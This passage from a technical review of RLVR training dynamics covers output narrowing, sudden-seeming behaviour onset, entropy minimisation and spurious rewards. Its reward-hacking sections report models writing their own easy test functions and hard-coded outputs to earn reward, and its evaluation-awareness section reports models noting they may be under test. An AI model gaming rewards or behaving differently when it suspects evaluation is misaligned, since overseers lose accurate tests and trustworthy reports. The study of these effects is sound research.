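| 75 | 12.9% | 28.3% |
| 150 | 32.3% | 15.2% |
| 275 | 28.5% | 11.1% |

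Coverage rose at first, while the model was still learning the required answer format, then fell by two thirds between steps 50 and 275. It also fell from 56% to 29% on the 58 problems that the model solved at both checkpoints, so the decline wasn't limited to problems the model could no longer solve. A separate model trained with GRPO showed a similar decline, from 47% to 27%.

Zhou and Li then tried to recover the lost solutions at step 275 by raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1, using 64 samples on each of 100 problems. Coverage rose only from 11.1% to 12.7%, while accuracy fell from 27.8% to 26.4%. Splitting the 64 samples evenly between the checkpoints at steps 50 and 275 raised coverage to 21.1%, so the small number of samples was not the main obstacle, although accuracy dropped to 16.1%.

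The test at temperature 1 is weak evidence on its own, because it could undo a uniform widening of the logit gaps only up to a factor of about 1.4. However, Zhou and Li report that coverage still declined when they varied the temperature, the top-p limit and the maximum output length.

They trace the loss to the beginning of each solution. They call the first number and operator an "entrance", so solutions that begin with "4 ×" share one entrance. They took 1,530 correct solutions written by a program and compared the probabilities that the model assigned to them at steps 25 and 275. The log-probability of tokens up to the first operator fell by an average of 4.50 nats per token, which lowers the probability by a factor of about 90. For later tokens, it fell by 0.28 nats, a factor of about 1.3.

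This difference alone would not rule out a uniform factor. Multiplying all logit gaps by the same factor reduces the probability of unlikely tokens far more than it changes that of nearly certain ones, and the first number has more plausible options than the arithmetic that follows. A further experiment tested whether the model could still finish the solutions it no longer started. The researchers supplied an entrance, such as "Let me try: 4 *", and the model wrote the rest. At step 275, it completed a correct solution from the supplied entrance 21% of the time, compared with 2% when it had to choose the entrance itself. At step 50, the completion rate from a supplied entrance was 11%.

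Twenty-eight entrances had led to correct solutions at step 50 but never did so in 320 samples at step 275. When Zhou and Li supplied these entrances, the later checkpoint completed correct solutions 53% of the time, about as often as the earlier one (48%). The later checkpoint could still carry out these solutions but almost never started them on its own.

A single temperature is poorly suited to reversing this kind of change. Suppose an alternative first token has a probability of 0.1% and one other token has nearly all the rest. Raising the alternative to 20% takes a temperature of about 5. At that temperature, the probability of a later token with one alternative falls from 99.99% to 86%. If ten such tokens follow, the chance of getting all of them right drops from 99.9% to 23%. The model would begin more varied solutions but make mistakes in most of them.

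Changing the parameters recovered more coverage than raising the temperature did, though far from all of it. Zhou and Li blended the parameters of layers 20 to 28 at step 275 with those from step 50. Coverage rose from 11.1% to 15.2%, and accuracy was 30.5%, with no sign of falling.

Early narrowing may also help explain why Yue and colleagues could not restore the base model's performance by matching its entropy. Zhou and Li tested a SimpleRL version of Qwen2.5-7B on six mathematics benchmarks. Training had lowered the entropy of the first calculation in a solution from 1.06 to 0.74 nats, and on every benchmark it had changed token probabilities more before that calculation was complete than afterwards. The average entropy of all tokens would not show this difference. The pattern is not universal. In the OLMo-3 series of 7-billion-parameter models, reinforcement learning raised accuracy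 from 51% to 61% but lowered the entropy of the first calculation only from 1.27 to 1.14 nats.

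## Why a behaviour can seem to switch on during training

A behaviour's rate can stay flat for many training steps and then climb steeply. This can happen when the model already favours the behaviour and its output distribution narrows. A steady rise in log-odds can also look sudden when plotted as a percentage. A test with too few samples can show a rate of zero until the behaviour is fairly common. Sometimes training really does make almost no progress until the model happens to sample the behaviour and earn a reward for it. More than one of these causes can act in the same run.

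### Narrowing of an existing favourite

In the earlier example, narrowing multiplied the log-odds of checking by about ten, which raised its rate from 60% to 98%. If that factor grows steadily during training, the rate climbs fastest at the start and then levels off, with no flat stretch before the climb. Entropy usually falls fastest early in RLVR, so a behaviour that rises through narrowing alone should rise early.

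If, on each prompt, a single choice between two options determines whether the behaviour occurs, narrowing can at most double the average rate across prompts. It lowers the rate on prompts that start below 50%, and it can at most double the rate on the others because no rate exceeds 100%. A rise from 2% to 20% therefore needs another explanation, unless the model chooses among many options or the behaviour depends on several tokens.

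### A steady rise in log-odds

Suppose the log-odds of a behaviour on one prompt start at −7, and each training step adds 0.05:

L(t) = −7 + 0.05t

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(7 − 0.05t))

| Step | Log-odds | Sampled rate | Greedy result | Chance that 100 samples show none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −7 | 0.09% | 0 | 91% |
| 40 | −5 | 0.7% | 0 | 51% |
| 60 | −4 | 1.8% | 0 | 16% |
| 100 | −2 | 12% | 0 | almost none |
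| 140 | 0 | 50% | changes from 0 to 1 | almost none |
| 180 | +2 | 88% | 1 | almost none |

The log-odds rise by the same amount at every step, but the rate p rises by about 0.05 · p(1 − p) per step. That is less than 0.005 percentage points at step 0 and 1.25 points at step 140. The rate climbs from 10% to 90% between steps 96 and 184. The greedy result on this prompt changes all at once at step 140, although nothing about the training changes there.

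Plotting training steps on a logarithmic axis makes the climb look even steeper. The first 96 steps would take up nearly as much width as two tenfold increases, and the climb from 10% to 90% would take up less than a third of the width of one.

Averaging over prompts smooths the curve. If the starting log-odds are spread evenly between −9 and −5, the greedy rate rises from zero to 100% between steps 100 and 180, while the average sampled rate rises from 17% to 83%.

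### What a small test misses

At step 0 the behaviour's rate is 0.09%, so an investigator who draws 100 samples per checkpoint would probably not see it. Seeing it at least once with 95% probability would take about 3,300 samples. By step 40 the rate has risen sevenfold, but 100 samples would still contain no instance of it about half the time. Zero occurrences in 100 samples are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, which the behaviour doesn't reach until step 70.

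Small samples can also add false jumps in the middle of a curve. For a rate near 50%, *What Broke & Why* gives a 95% margin of error of 9.8 percentage points with 100 samples and 3.1 points with 1,000. With 100 samples, the measured rates of two checkpoints could easily differ by 10 points even if their true rates were the same.

### When training has to wait for a sample

Training can reinforce a behaviour directly only after the model has sampled it. If a behaviour has a probability of 0.1%, a GRPO group of 16 answers has a 1.6% chance of containing it. A training step with 32 such groups has a 40% chance of containing at least one example, assuming the behaviour is equally likely on all 32 questions. For a one-in-a-million behaviour, the chance per step is 0.05%, and the average wait is about 2,000 steps. The wait is random, so the behaviour can start to become more common at very different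 steps in repeated runs.

The need for samples also explains why the ordinary policy gradient has a longer plateau than the natural one. Suppose the behaviour earns a reward of 1 and the only alternative earns 0. The average reward is p, so the behaviour has an advantage of 1 − p and the alternative has an advantage of −p. In the softmax formula that *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) derives, the ordinary gradient multiplies each option's advantage by its probability. The behaviour's logit therefore rises by η · p(1 − p), and the alternative's falls by the same amount. The natural gradient leaves out the factor of probability, so the logits change by η(1 − p) and −ηp. Subtracting one change from the other gives the change in log-odds:

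ordinary: ΔL = 2η · p(1 − p)

natural: ΔL = η

The natural gradient produces exactly the steady rise described above. Under the ordinary gradient, the log-odds hardly move while p is small, because a rare behaviour appears in few samples and so contributes little to the average update.

GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is √(p(1 − p)) in a very large group. This puts it between the other two methods. In the table, each method starts at log-odds of −7 with η = 0.05.

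| Method | Change in log-odds per step | Steps from 0.09% to 10% | Steps from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural gradient | η | 96 | 88 |
| GRPO, very large groups | 2η√(p(1 − p)) | 608 | 107 |
| Ordinary gradient | 2η · p(1 − p) | 10,973 | 266 |

Developers would choose a different learning rate for each method, so the length of the plateau relative to the climb matters more than the step counts. The plateau lasts about as long as the climb under the natural gradient, 6 times as long under GRPO and 41 times as long under the ordinary gradient. With groups of 16, GRPO's plateau would be longer than the table shows, because most groups would contain no example of the behaviour.

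Other behaviours that earn some reward can also delay a behaviour's rise. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives an example with three options, where the worst option starts at a probability of 94%. If the best option starts at 5% and the second best at 1%, training with the ordinary gradient gets close to the best policy within 100 iterations. If those two probabilities are swapped, training first moves toward the second-best option and takes more than 7,000 iterations to move away from it. Both starting points have the same entropy, 0.25 nats, and the same greedy choice, so neither measurement would have helped predict the difference.

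The wait can be even longer when success requires several decisions in a row. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) constructs a chain of decisions in which the best action at an early point initially becomes less likely. Its logit stays the lowest of three until training has made enough progress on later decisions. For language models, *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) proposes a theory of plateaus followed by jumps, in which rewards become useful when the training problems are near the limit of the model's current ability.

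### Waiting and reward hacking

Reward hacking is earning reward through a loophole instead of doing the intended task. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studies when it takes over, using 325 training runs of two Qwen3 models on programming problems. In one environment, the prompt mentions a test function without showing it, and the model can earn full reward by writing its own easy version. The paper defines the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled answers are hacks.

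A model that hacked more before training did not always reach the onset sooner. Sampling more answers per prompt could make the onset earlier, as expected if the model has to find the loophole by chance. The onset also varied between runs that differed only in random seed. When Deng and colleagues used the median onset of five runs to predict the median of five others with the same settings, the average error was 24%.

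An onset step alone does not show that training had to wait, because a smooth S-curve also passes 50% at some step. Variation between runs and the effect of extra samples are better evidence. In a second environment, the model could pass by writing code that fitted only the visible examples. Ordinary wrong solutions of this kind were common at first, but much rarer answers with hard-coded outputs eventually dominated, even though narrowing would normally have favoured the common ones.

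A model also learns to exploit a loophole more easily when doing so often coincides with doing the task well. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), exploitation began between step 68 and step 478, depending on the bias in the scoring. It began later for biases that were more weakly linked to real task success early in training.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) shows that a model can learn to hack quickly even when its measured hacking rate starts near zero. Only two of eight models learned to exploit a loophole during reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then gave the others supervised training on about 15,600 examples, of which 1.2% showed hacking. Hacking rates were still close to zero when reinforcement learning began, but most of these models learned to hack within 100 steps. Two of them reached hacking rates above 96%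 in the final evaluation, while Llama3.1-8B stayed near zero throughout. Fewer than 200 examples had apparently made hacking likely enough to be discovered during reinforcement learning, but still too rare to stand out in a test.

### Telling the causes apart

The table summarises what each cause would look like for a choice between two options.

| Cause | Sampled rate | Greedy result on one prompt | Entropy of the choice |
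|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowing of a favourite | Rises from a visible level, fastest at first | Stays at 1 | Falls from the start |
| Steady rise in log-odds | Follows an S-curve | Changes from 0 to 1 when the rate passes 50% | Rises to 0.69 nats at a rate of 50%, then falls |
| Detection limit | Reads zero while the true rate is already rising | Stays at 0 until the true rate passes 50% | Starts to rise while the measured rate is still zero |
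| Threshold in training | Stays nearly flat, then climbs at a step that varies between runs | Changes from 0 to 1 during the climb | Stays nearly flat, then rises and falls |

A change in the greedy result rules out pure narrowing at the token level, but it is consistent with all the other causes. To distinguish a steady rise from a threshold, an investigator needs to know whether the log-odds of the behaviour were already moving while the measured rate was still flat. Detecting that movement requires thousands of samples or direct access to the token probabilities. Policy entropy is little help because it is an average over all tokens.

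### Jumps created by the metric

A similar debate concerns abilities that seem to appear suddenly as language models get larger. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many of these jumps come from scoring methods that turn a smooth improvement into a step, though they accepted that some real discontinuities might exist.

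For example, suppose a task requires ten correct tokens in a row, and each is correct with the same probability. As that probability rises from 50% to 70%, 90% and 95%, the share of fully correct answers climbs from 0.1% to 3%, 35% and 60%. Greedy decoding adds the all-or-nothing threshold described earlier.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that the jumps remain with continuous measures. On two multiple-choice benchmarks, the probability of the correct answer began to improve only after the pretraining loss fell below a certain level. The Brier score, which measures the squared error of the predicted probabilities, showed the same pattern. This answers the objection about scoring each question as right or wrong, but it doesn't rule out a smooth change in log-odds, because a steady rise in log-odds produces an S-curve in probability.

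*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) provides stronger evidence that runs really differ, although its models were not trained with reinforcement learning. It compared small addition models trained from many random seeds by their highest loss on any token of the correct answer. Loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, so it does not squeeze small probabilities together near zero, as a percentage does. The results still formed separate clusters.

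### One answer format takes over

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained models from scratch on known data that included up to three sets of worked problems, each with its own format. TinyGSM solutions are Python functions with a fixed name, OpenMathInstruct1 solutions put code between special tags, and OpenMathInstruct2 solutions are in ordinary prose. During reinforcement learning on school arithmetic, one format took over the models' outputs within the first pass through the training problems, at the same time as the largest gain in accuracy.

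The format that came to dominate was not always the most common one at the start. A model with 150 million parameters began with 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format, then switched to TinyGSM. With twice as much OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the model began with similar shares but settled on OpenMathInstruct1, even though its TinyGSM answers were more accurate at the start, and its overall accuracy fell. A model with a billion parameters moved to prose, its rarest format at the start.

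Narrowing could have made a format that started at 28% dominant if the other 62% had been split among several less likely openings. But it is a poor general explanation, because similar starting shares led to opposite formats becoming dominant. A detection limit or a long wait for a first sample is also an unlikely explanation, because both formats were common from the start. Moving from 28% to 95% requires a rise of only 3.9 in log-odds, which would take 78 steps on the S-curve in the earlier example.

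Zhao and colleagues used greedy decoding to measure accuracy on a single attempt and a temperature of 0.7 for scores based on 64 samples. They do not say which setting they used for the format shares. If the shares came from greedy outputs, the model's first choice must have changed on many prompts, and narrowing at the token level cannot explain that change. They measured diversity with pass@64 rather than entropy, and pass@64 fell slightly by the end of training.

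Other versions of the experiment suggest that continual resampling causes one format to dominate. Expert iteration, which repeatedly fine-tunes the original base model on correct samples, produced only a mild shift toward one format. Zhao and colleagues suspect that returning to the base model each time slows the shift. In one GRPO run, prose seemed about to become dominant before the model abruptly switched to TinyGSM, with a temporary drop in accuracy. Neither narrowing nor a steady rise in log-odds predicts such a reversal.

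### Self-reflection before reinforcement learning

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base, became known for an "aha moment" in which it seemed to discover how to question its own reasoning. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) tested the base model on 500 competition problems and found that it already showed a fair amount of self-reflection. Reflection was more frequent after training, but answers with reflection were not necessarily more accurate.

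Smaller models show the same thing. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) found self-reflection in a pretrained Qwen2.5 model, though at a much lower rate than in a version fine-tuned on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) gave partly trained models incorrect reasoning followed by "Wait," and found that they could notice the error well before any reinforcement learning. The rise during training isn't always sudden, either. *SRPO* (2025) counted responses with reflective phrases and reported little reflection at first, then a gradual increase.

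These results show that reflection was not new behaviour in the models tested. They don't show whether training narrowed the models' output distribution or changed their preferences, because a count of reflective phrases does not show whether reflection was a model's most likely option.

In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) tracked how often many openly released models wrote the word "wait" during training. They examined 18 reinforcement-learning runs whose base models hardly ever wrote it. Accuracy rose by a median of 43 points, but in 17 runs "wait" stayed below 0.05 occurrences per 1,000 tokens. In the other run, which used a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, the rate rose from one occurrence in 434,190 tokens to 0.29 per 1,000. Kou and colleagues suggest that this base model had learned the habit from reasoning data in pretraining. If so, the habit was already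 there for training to reinforce, even though a count of one made it look absent.

Where the base model already wrote "wait", the measured increase depended heavily on temperature. In a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model, the word went from 4.9 to 12.4 occurrences per 1,000 tokens at temperature 1, a 2.5-fold increase. At temperature 0.6, it went from 5.1 to 76.5, a 15-fold increase. Repetition probably accounts for part of the higher figure, since 29% of the trained model's responses at 0.6 reached the length limit.

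This model also became more selective about when to write "wait". Kou and colleagues gave it partial solutions with and without an inserted arithmetic error. The share of continuations that soon included "wait" rose from 47% to 74% after an error, and from 20% to 25% after correct work. Narrowing could produce this difference if the base model already favoured "wait" after most errors. Greedy decoding on the same partial solutions would help check this, but the published measurements come from sampled text.

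### Evaluation awareness

Some models mention in their reasoning that they may be taking a test. This matters for safety because a model that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, 2026) describes how such reasoning grew while OpenAI trained o3 to be more capable, before any safety training. The share of samples that mentioned an alignment evaluation rose from 2% to 20.6% on tests of whether the model behaves as intended, but stayed at zero on tests of ability.

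Narrowing can at most double the rate of a behaviour that depends on a single two-way choice, so a tenfold rise suggests that the model's preference changed. That limit may not apply here, however, because a long chain of reasoning offers many places to mention a test and many ways to phrase it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya do not report the temperature, entropy or greedy rates that would show whether the preference changed.

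The behaviour already appeared in 2% of samples. When asked directly, the model did not become significantly better at telling real tasks from evaluations. Schoen and Nitishinskaya take this as a sign that its tendency to mention tests changed more than its ability to recognise them. Longer reasoning does not fully explain the change, because in one scenario, about falsifying logs, a broader category of reasoning about oversight and rewards became more common while the length of the reasoning stayed roughly constant.

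The two percentages also don't show a sudden switch. If every prompt behaved alike, the rise from 2% to 20.6% would be an increase of 2.5 in log-odds. Another increase of the same size would take the rate to 77%, which would look like a much larger jump when plotted as a percentage.

*tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, provides a more detailed series. It measured ten openly released checkpoints of the reasoning model *OLMo-3.1-32B-Think* between steps 50 and 2,300 of RLVR, using eight samples for each of 444 safety prompts. The model's mentions of being tested rose about 1.5-fold on average and 2- to 2.5-fold on one benchmark. The increase was uneven, with no single jump.

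Reinforcement learning didn't introduce the behaviour in this model either. At the end of pretraining, about 1.2% of its reasoning mentioned a test. Supervised training then raised the rate sharply, and 21% of the training answers the researchers checked contained such remarks. A later stage of training on preferred and rejected answers lowered the rate before RLVR raised it again. The average increase during RLVR is small enough for narrowing to explain, but the post doesn't report the temperature, entropy or greedy rates that could confirm this or rule it out.

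Another language model judged which reasoning counted as a mention of being tested, and the choice of judge can affect the measured trend. Kou and colleagues compared two language-model judges with a panel of human experts on 60 sentences from before and after reinforcement learning. The experts found that the rate of genuine revisions rose from 1% to 16%. One judge's results were close to the experts', but the other's showed a fall from 26% to 13%.

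## Training that only narrows, and training that keeps entropy up

Two kinds of experiment try to separate the effects of narrowing from those of learning. In the first, researchers train a model to concentrate its output without telling it which answers are right, so a correctness reward can't explain any gain. This has raised some models' scores by more than 20 points and others' hardly at all, and the gains often vanish if the training continues. In the second, researchers reward correct answers but keep entropy from falling, and models have still made large gains.

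### Narrowing without training

The simplest way to narrow a model is to lower its temperature. Talwar and colleagues compared this with methods that aim for the power distribution, which here raises the probability of each whole text to the fourth power. The table shows accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Phi-3.5-mini-instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
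| Ordinary sampling | 39.0% | 73.1% | 38.9% |
| Temperature 0.25 | 63.1% | 75.4% | 41.7% |
| Power sampling (sequential Monte Carlo) | 70.6% | 76.9% | 46.6% |
| Repeated selection of probable texts | 70.0% | 76.9% | 45.6% |
| Training toward the power distribution | collapsed | 78.4% | 43.6% |

Lowering the temperature raised the base model's score by 24 points, from 39% to 63%. If reinforcement learning had produced the same gain, the score alone would be no evidence that the model had learned anything. The other two models gained only 2 or 3 points. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, a lower temperature changed no model's score by more than 3 points.

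Power sampling is meant to narrow the distribution over whole texts instead of single tokens. In Karan and Du's version, the model writes a text and then repeatedly rewrites parts of it. The sampler accepts or rejects each rewrite based on how probable the new text is compared with the old one, correcting for how likely the model is to propose each. Given enough rewrites, the results would follow the power distribution exactly.

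Talwar and colleagues argue that the sampler needs far more rewrites than is practical. They found that the correction matters little at high powers, so the sampler mostly moves toward more probable texts and then gets stuck. The sequential Monte Carlo version has a similar problem. It extends 64 partial texts in parallel and periodically copies those with the highest weights, but within 64 tokens about eight texts had nearly all the weight. By the end of one run, there were only six distinct beginnings among the surviving texts.

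A much cruder method did almost as well, scoring within a point of sequential Monte Carlo on MATH500 for all three models. It extends 16 texts in parallel and, every 64 tokens, keeps the four most probable and copies them. The benefit of power sampling therefore seems to come from finding texts to which the model assigns high probability, not from matching a particular distribution. None of these methods uses any information about correctness, so they all still test what narrowing can do.

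### Entropy minimisation on one prompt

Gao, Chen and colleagues (*One-shot Entropy Minimization*, 2025) narrowed models by training them to be more certain. Their loss was the average entropy of the next-token distribution over the model's own answers, with no reward. They used a single prompt, a word problem about wind pressure on a sail, and only ten training steps.

If every token had its own independent logit, a small step would change each logit in proportion to pₖ (H + ln pₖ), the score Sₖ from the earlier analysis of single tokens. The most probable token would always get the largest increase, so this training could never make another token the most probable. A real network shares parameters between contexts, so training on the sail problem can still change which token is most probable in other contexts.

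The table gives average scores on six benchmarks of mathematics, logic and code.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29.2% | 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.3% | 42.9% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 32.0% | 33.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 50.3% | 49.8% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo, already trained with RLVR | 49.3% | 44.5% |

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, ten steps of entropy minimisation matched or beat several RLVR runs, including one that averaged 47.2% after 1,000 steps on 1,200 problems. On MATH500, the two methods scored 78.8% and 78.6%. The result did not carry over to LLaMA, whose average rose by only a point and whose MATH500 score fell from 49.0% to 42.6%.

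These figures are favourable to entropy minimisation because Gao and colleagues report peak performance, which came around step 10. Performance then declined, although entropy kept falling. In their repeated runs, average scores could differ by a factor of two between random seeds. The method also uses some information about correctness, because they chose a prompt that the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, which requires knowing the answer.

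Models trained with entropy minimisation scored steadily lower as the sampling temperature rose, while models trained with reinforcement learning often scored higher. Gao and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning promotes tokens that started out unlikely, and that these often end up in the middle of the ranking, where they are sampled only at higher temperatures. They did not test this by tracking token ranks. Yue and colleagues, however, found that a trained model's scores stayed stable across temperatures rather than improving.

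Entropy minimisation also made the pooled logits more skewed toward high values, while reinforcement learning made them less skewed. Multiplying all logits by the same factor would leave the skewness unchanged, so on the same texts neither change could be uniform narrowing. Applying reinforcement learning after entropy minimisation improved performance, but applying entropy minimisation after reinforcement learning steadily reduced it.

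### Rewarding confidence

Another method that leaves out correctness keeps the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm but rewards the model for being confident. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, ran GRPO with three such rewards. These were the negative of the average token entropy, the average log-probability of the tokens in the answer, and self-certainty, which measures how far each next-token distribution is from uniform. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that all three lower policy entropy.

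With self-certainty as the reward, Qwen2.5-3B's score on MATH500 rose from 52.4% to 58.3% in 20 steps, then fell to 45.4% by step 80. The instruction-tuned version's score fell from 63.6% to 49.6% with no initial gain. A 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on a lot of mathematics kept improving, from 53.2% to 67.0%.

Zhang and colleagues used greedy decoding for these scores, so the early gain cannot come from sampled answers moving toward greedy ones. The greedy answers themselves changed. Their counts for Qwen2.5-3B show how:

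| Training step | Right answer, right format | Right answer, wrong format | All right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

The scoring program accepted a correct answer only if it was in the required format. By step 20, the model had learned to put its answers in the required box, but it gave two fewer correct answers than before. By step 40, it gave 30 fewer. The whole early gain in score therefore came from formatting, which the score alone would not have shown.

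Zhang and colleagues link the better formatting to shorter answers with less hesitation. In one example, Qwen3-1.7B found the correct answer, began checking it with another approach and reached the length limit before boxing it. After 40 steps of training on token entropy, it answered the same question directly. After 80 steps, it added the x terms incorrectly on another problem and, without checking, boxed −5x + 3 instead of −13x + 3.

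They also counted 14 words that often mark a change of direction, including "wait", "but" and "check". Training with self-certainty as the reward cut the frequency of these words by more than a third in Qwen3-1.7B and by more than half in Qwen2.5-3B. RLVR made "wait" more common in the OLMo-3 model that Kou and colleagues studied. The models differ, so this isn't a direct comparison, but it suggests that training a model to be more certain does not by itself make it check its work more often.

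### Probability and correctness as rewards

Mittal and colleagues made the closest comparison between narrowing and learning from a reward. They trained three small models with the same algorithm and changed only the reward. In one condition the reward was 1 for a correct answer, and in the other it was the log-probability of the whole answer under the base model. They sampled the trained models at temperature 1 with no top-p limit.

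| | Qwen2.5-3B, MATH500 | Llama-3.2-3B, MATH500 | Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | Qwen3-4B, HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58.3% | 38.2% | 29.5% | 9.4% |
| Beam search, no training | 69.2% | 44.8% | 30.0% | 6.7% |
| Probability reward, best checkpoint | 63.5% | 40.9% | 35.4% | 13.6% |
| Probability reward, last checkpoint | 19.6% | 1.9% | 12.0% | 4.9% |
| Correctness reward, last checkpoint | 66.9% | 51.5% | 40.9% | 16.6% |

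At its best checkpoint, the probability reward produced about 60% of the correctness reward's gain on Qwen2.5-3B, 20% on Llama and between 50% and 60% on the two harder competitions. Training with the probability reward then collapsed in every case, while training with the correctness reward stayed stable.

The probability reward kept rising while accuracy fell, so the collapse was not a failure of optimisation. Every extra token multiplies a text's probability by a number no greater than 1, so short texts tend to be more probable, and the model learned to write shorter and shorter answers. When Mittal and colleagues removed the advantage of stopping early by counting probability over a fixed number of tokens, Qwen2.5-3B finished at 60.0% accuracy instead of 19.6%, and Llama at 44.5% instead of 1.9%. Talwar and colleagues saw the same collapse when they trained Qwen2.5-7B toward the power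 distribution.

Milder narrowing avoided the problem and did surprisingly well. When Mittal and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B toward its original text probabilities raised to the power 1.25, it scored 35.2% on AIME 2024 and 15.3% on HMMT. Its gain on HMMT was about four fifths of the gain from the correctness reward. Part of the improvement could come from shorter answers, since training limited responses to 4,096 tokens, which is tight for competition problems.

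Beam search beat the correctness reward on Qwen2.5-3B, but beam search is nearly deterministic, whereas the trained model sampled at temperature 1. Using beam search on both models would have been fairer. The power-sampling results may be too low. At a power of 1, power sampling should match ordinary sampling, but in the tests it scored 47.7% on Qwen2.5-3B instead of 58.3%. Raising the power to 4 increased the score to 65.8%. Narrowing therefore added 18 points within the same software, more than twice the gain from the correctness reward.

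When training that only narrows a model does not reproduce a gain from RLVR, the gain may still come from narrowing. RLVR may narrow a model in a more useful way than these methods do, for example without favouring short answers, or by affecting some tokens much more than others. When narrowing does reproduce the gain, the gain was possible without learning, but RLVR could still have produced it through learning, since different changes to a model can lead to the same score. Comparing greedy outputs or token probabilities from both trained models would help to show whether they had changed in the same way.

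### Random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models using RLVR with random rewards. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH500, compared with 29.1 from correct rewards. They also report gains of at least 15 points from several other uninformative or misleading rewards, including rewards for wrong answers.

Random rewards favour no particular answer, so without clipping their effects would cancel out on average, though chance would still change the model at each step. *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gains to GRPO's clipping rule. The rule's upper bound limits increases in the probability of rare tokens but can't affect tokens that are already very likely, so random updates can amplify habits the model acquired in pretraining.

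One such habit was writing solutions as computer code without running it. Shao and colleagues found that the share of answers doing this rose from 65% to over 90%. If the chance of using code had been 65% on every problem, multiplying its log-odds by 3.5 would be enough to produce this rise. The rise could therefore be narrowing, and it would improve accuracy if solutions written as code were more often right.

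Correct rewards can have the opposite effect, making code less common. *Spurious Rewards* found this in the general-purpose Qwen2.5 model, and *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found it in Qwen2.5-7B on logic puzzles, where random and format-based rewards did not significantly reduce code use. A move away from a common habit could be a preference change, but counting code use doesn't show whether code was the model's first choice on each problem.

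Chandak, Goel and Prabhu question the size of the gains. They compared the baseline scores in several reinforcement-learning papers, starting with *Spurious Rewards*, with those from official releases and standardised evaluations. They argue that the papers understated how well the models did before training, and that training claimed to improve reasoning should at least beat putting a few worked examples in the prompt. The choice of baseline can affect the reported gain as much as the training does. For untrained Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, Gao and colleagues report 59.8%, while Talwar and colleagues report 39.0% or 63.1%, depending on the temperature.

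Another criticism is that the test problems may have been in the model's training data. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text of 54.6% of MATH500 problems from the first 60%, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. The gains from random rewards also largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer test. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated arithmetic problems. Accuracy improved steadily with correct rewards, became unstable with random ones and collapsed with inverted ones.

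Memorisation and narrowing are compatible explanations. If a model has memorised a solution and already gives it a high probability, narrowing will make the model produce it more often. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes a similar account, in which spurious rewards push Qwen2.5 to retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. Contamination would then explain why narrowing helped on MATH500 in particular, and why the gain is weak evidence about the model's reasoning.

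*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change entropy. It argues that its training data was uncontaminated because the competition problems it used do not appear among the listed training sources for Qwen2.5-Math. This would not rule out the main concern, which is that the model had memorised the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* describes an argument that the clipping bias is too small to explain the gains, which would instead depend on how strong the model already is.

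Random rewards can help models outside the Qwen family too. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) replaced the questions with random tokens and trained an OLMo-2 checkpoint with random rewards. The results differed sharply depending on whether the prompt kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem or contained only random tokens, and the same was true for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The instruction can prompt useful behaviour even without a problem to solve, and some of the random updates then reinforce that behaviour.

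Random rewards are a good test of whether a gain needs information about correctness. They don't isolate the effect of narrowing well, because they can by chance push a model toward an option it did not prefer, and some runs will benefit from this. *Checking the Checkers* describes the cause of the gains as unresolved because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping rules.

### Keeping entropy up

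Cui and colleagues developed two methods to prevent entropy collapse, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov. Both start by computing a value for each sampled token:

c = (ln p − mean of ln p) · (A − mean of A)

Here p is the token's probability, A is the advantage of its answer, and the means are over the whole batch. According to the covariance formula, updating on a token with a high value should lower entropy. Clip-Cov randomly picks some tokens whose values fall in a high range and leaves them out of the update. KL-Cov penalises changes in the probabilities of the tokens with the highest values.

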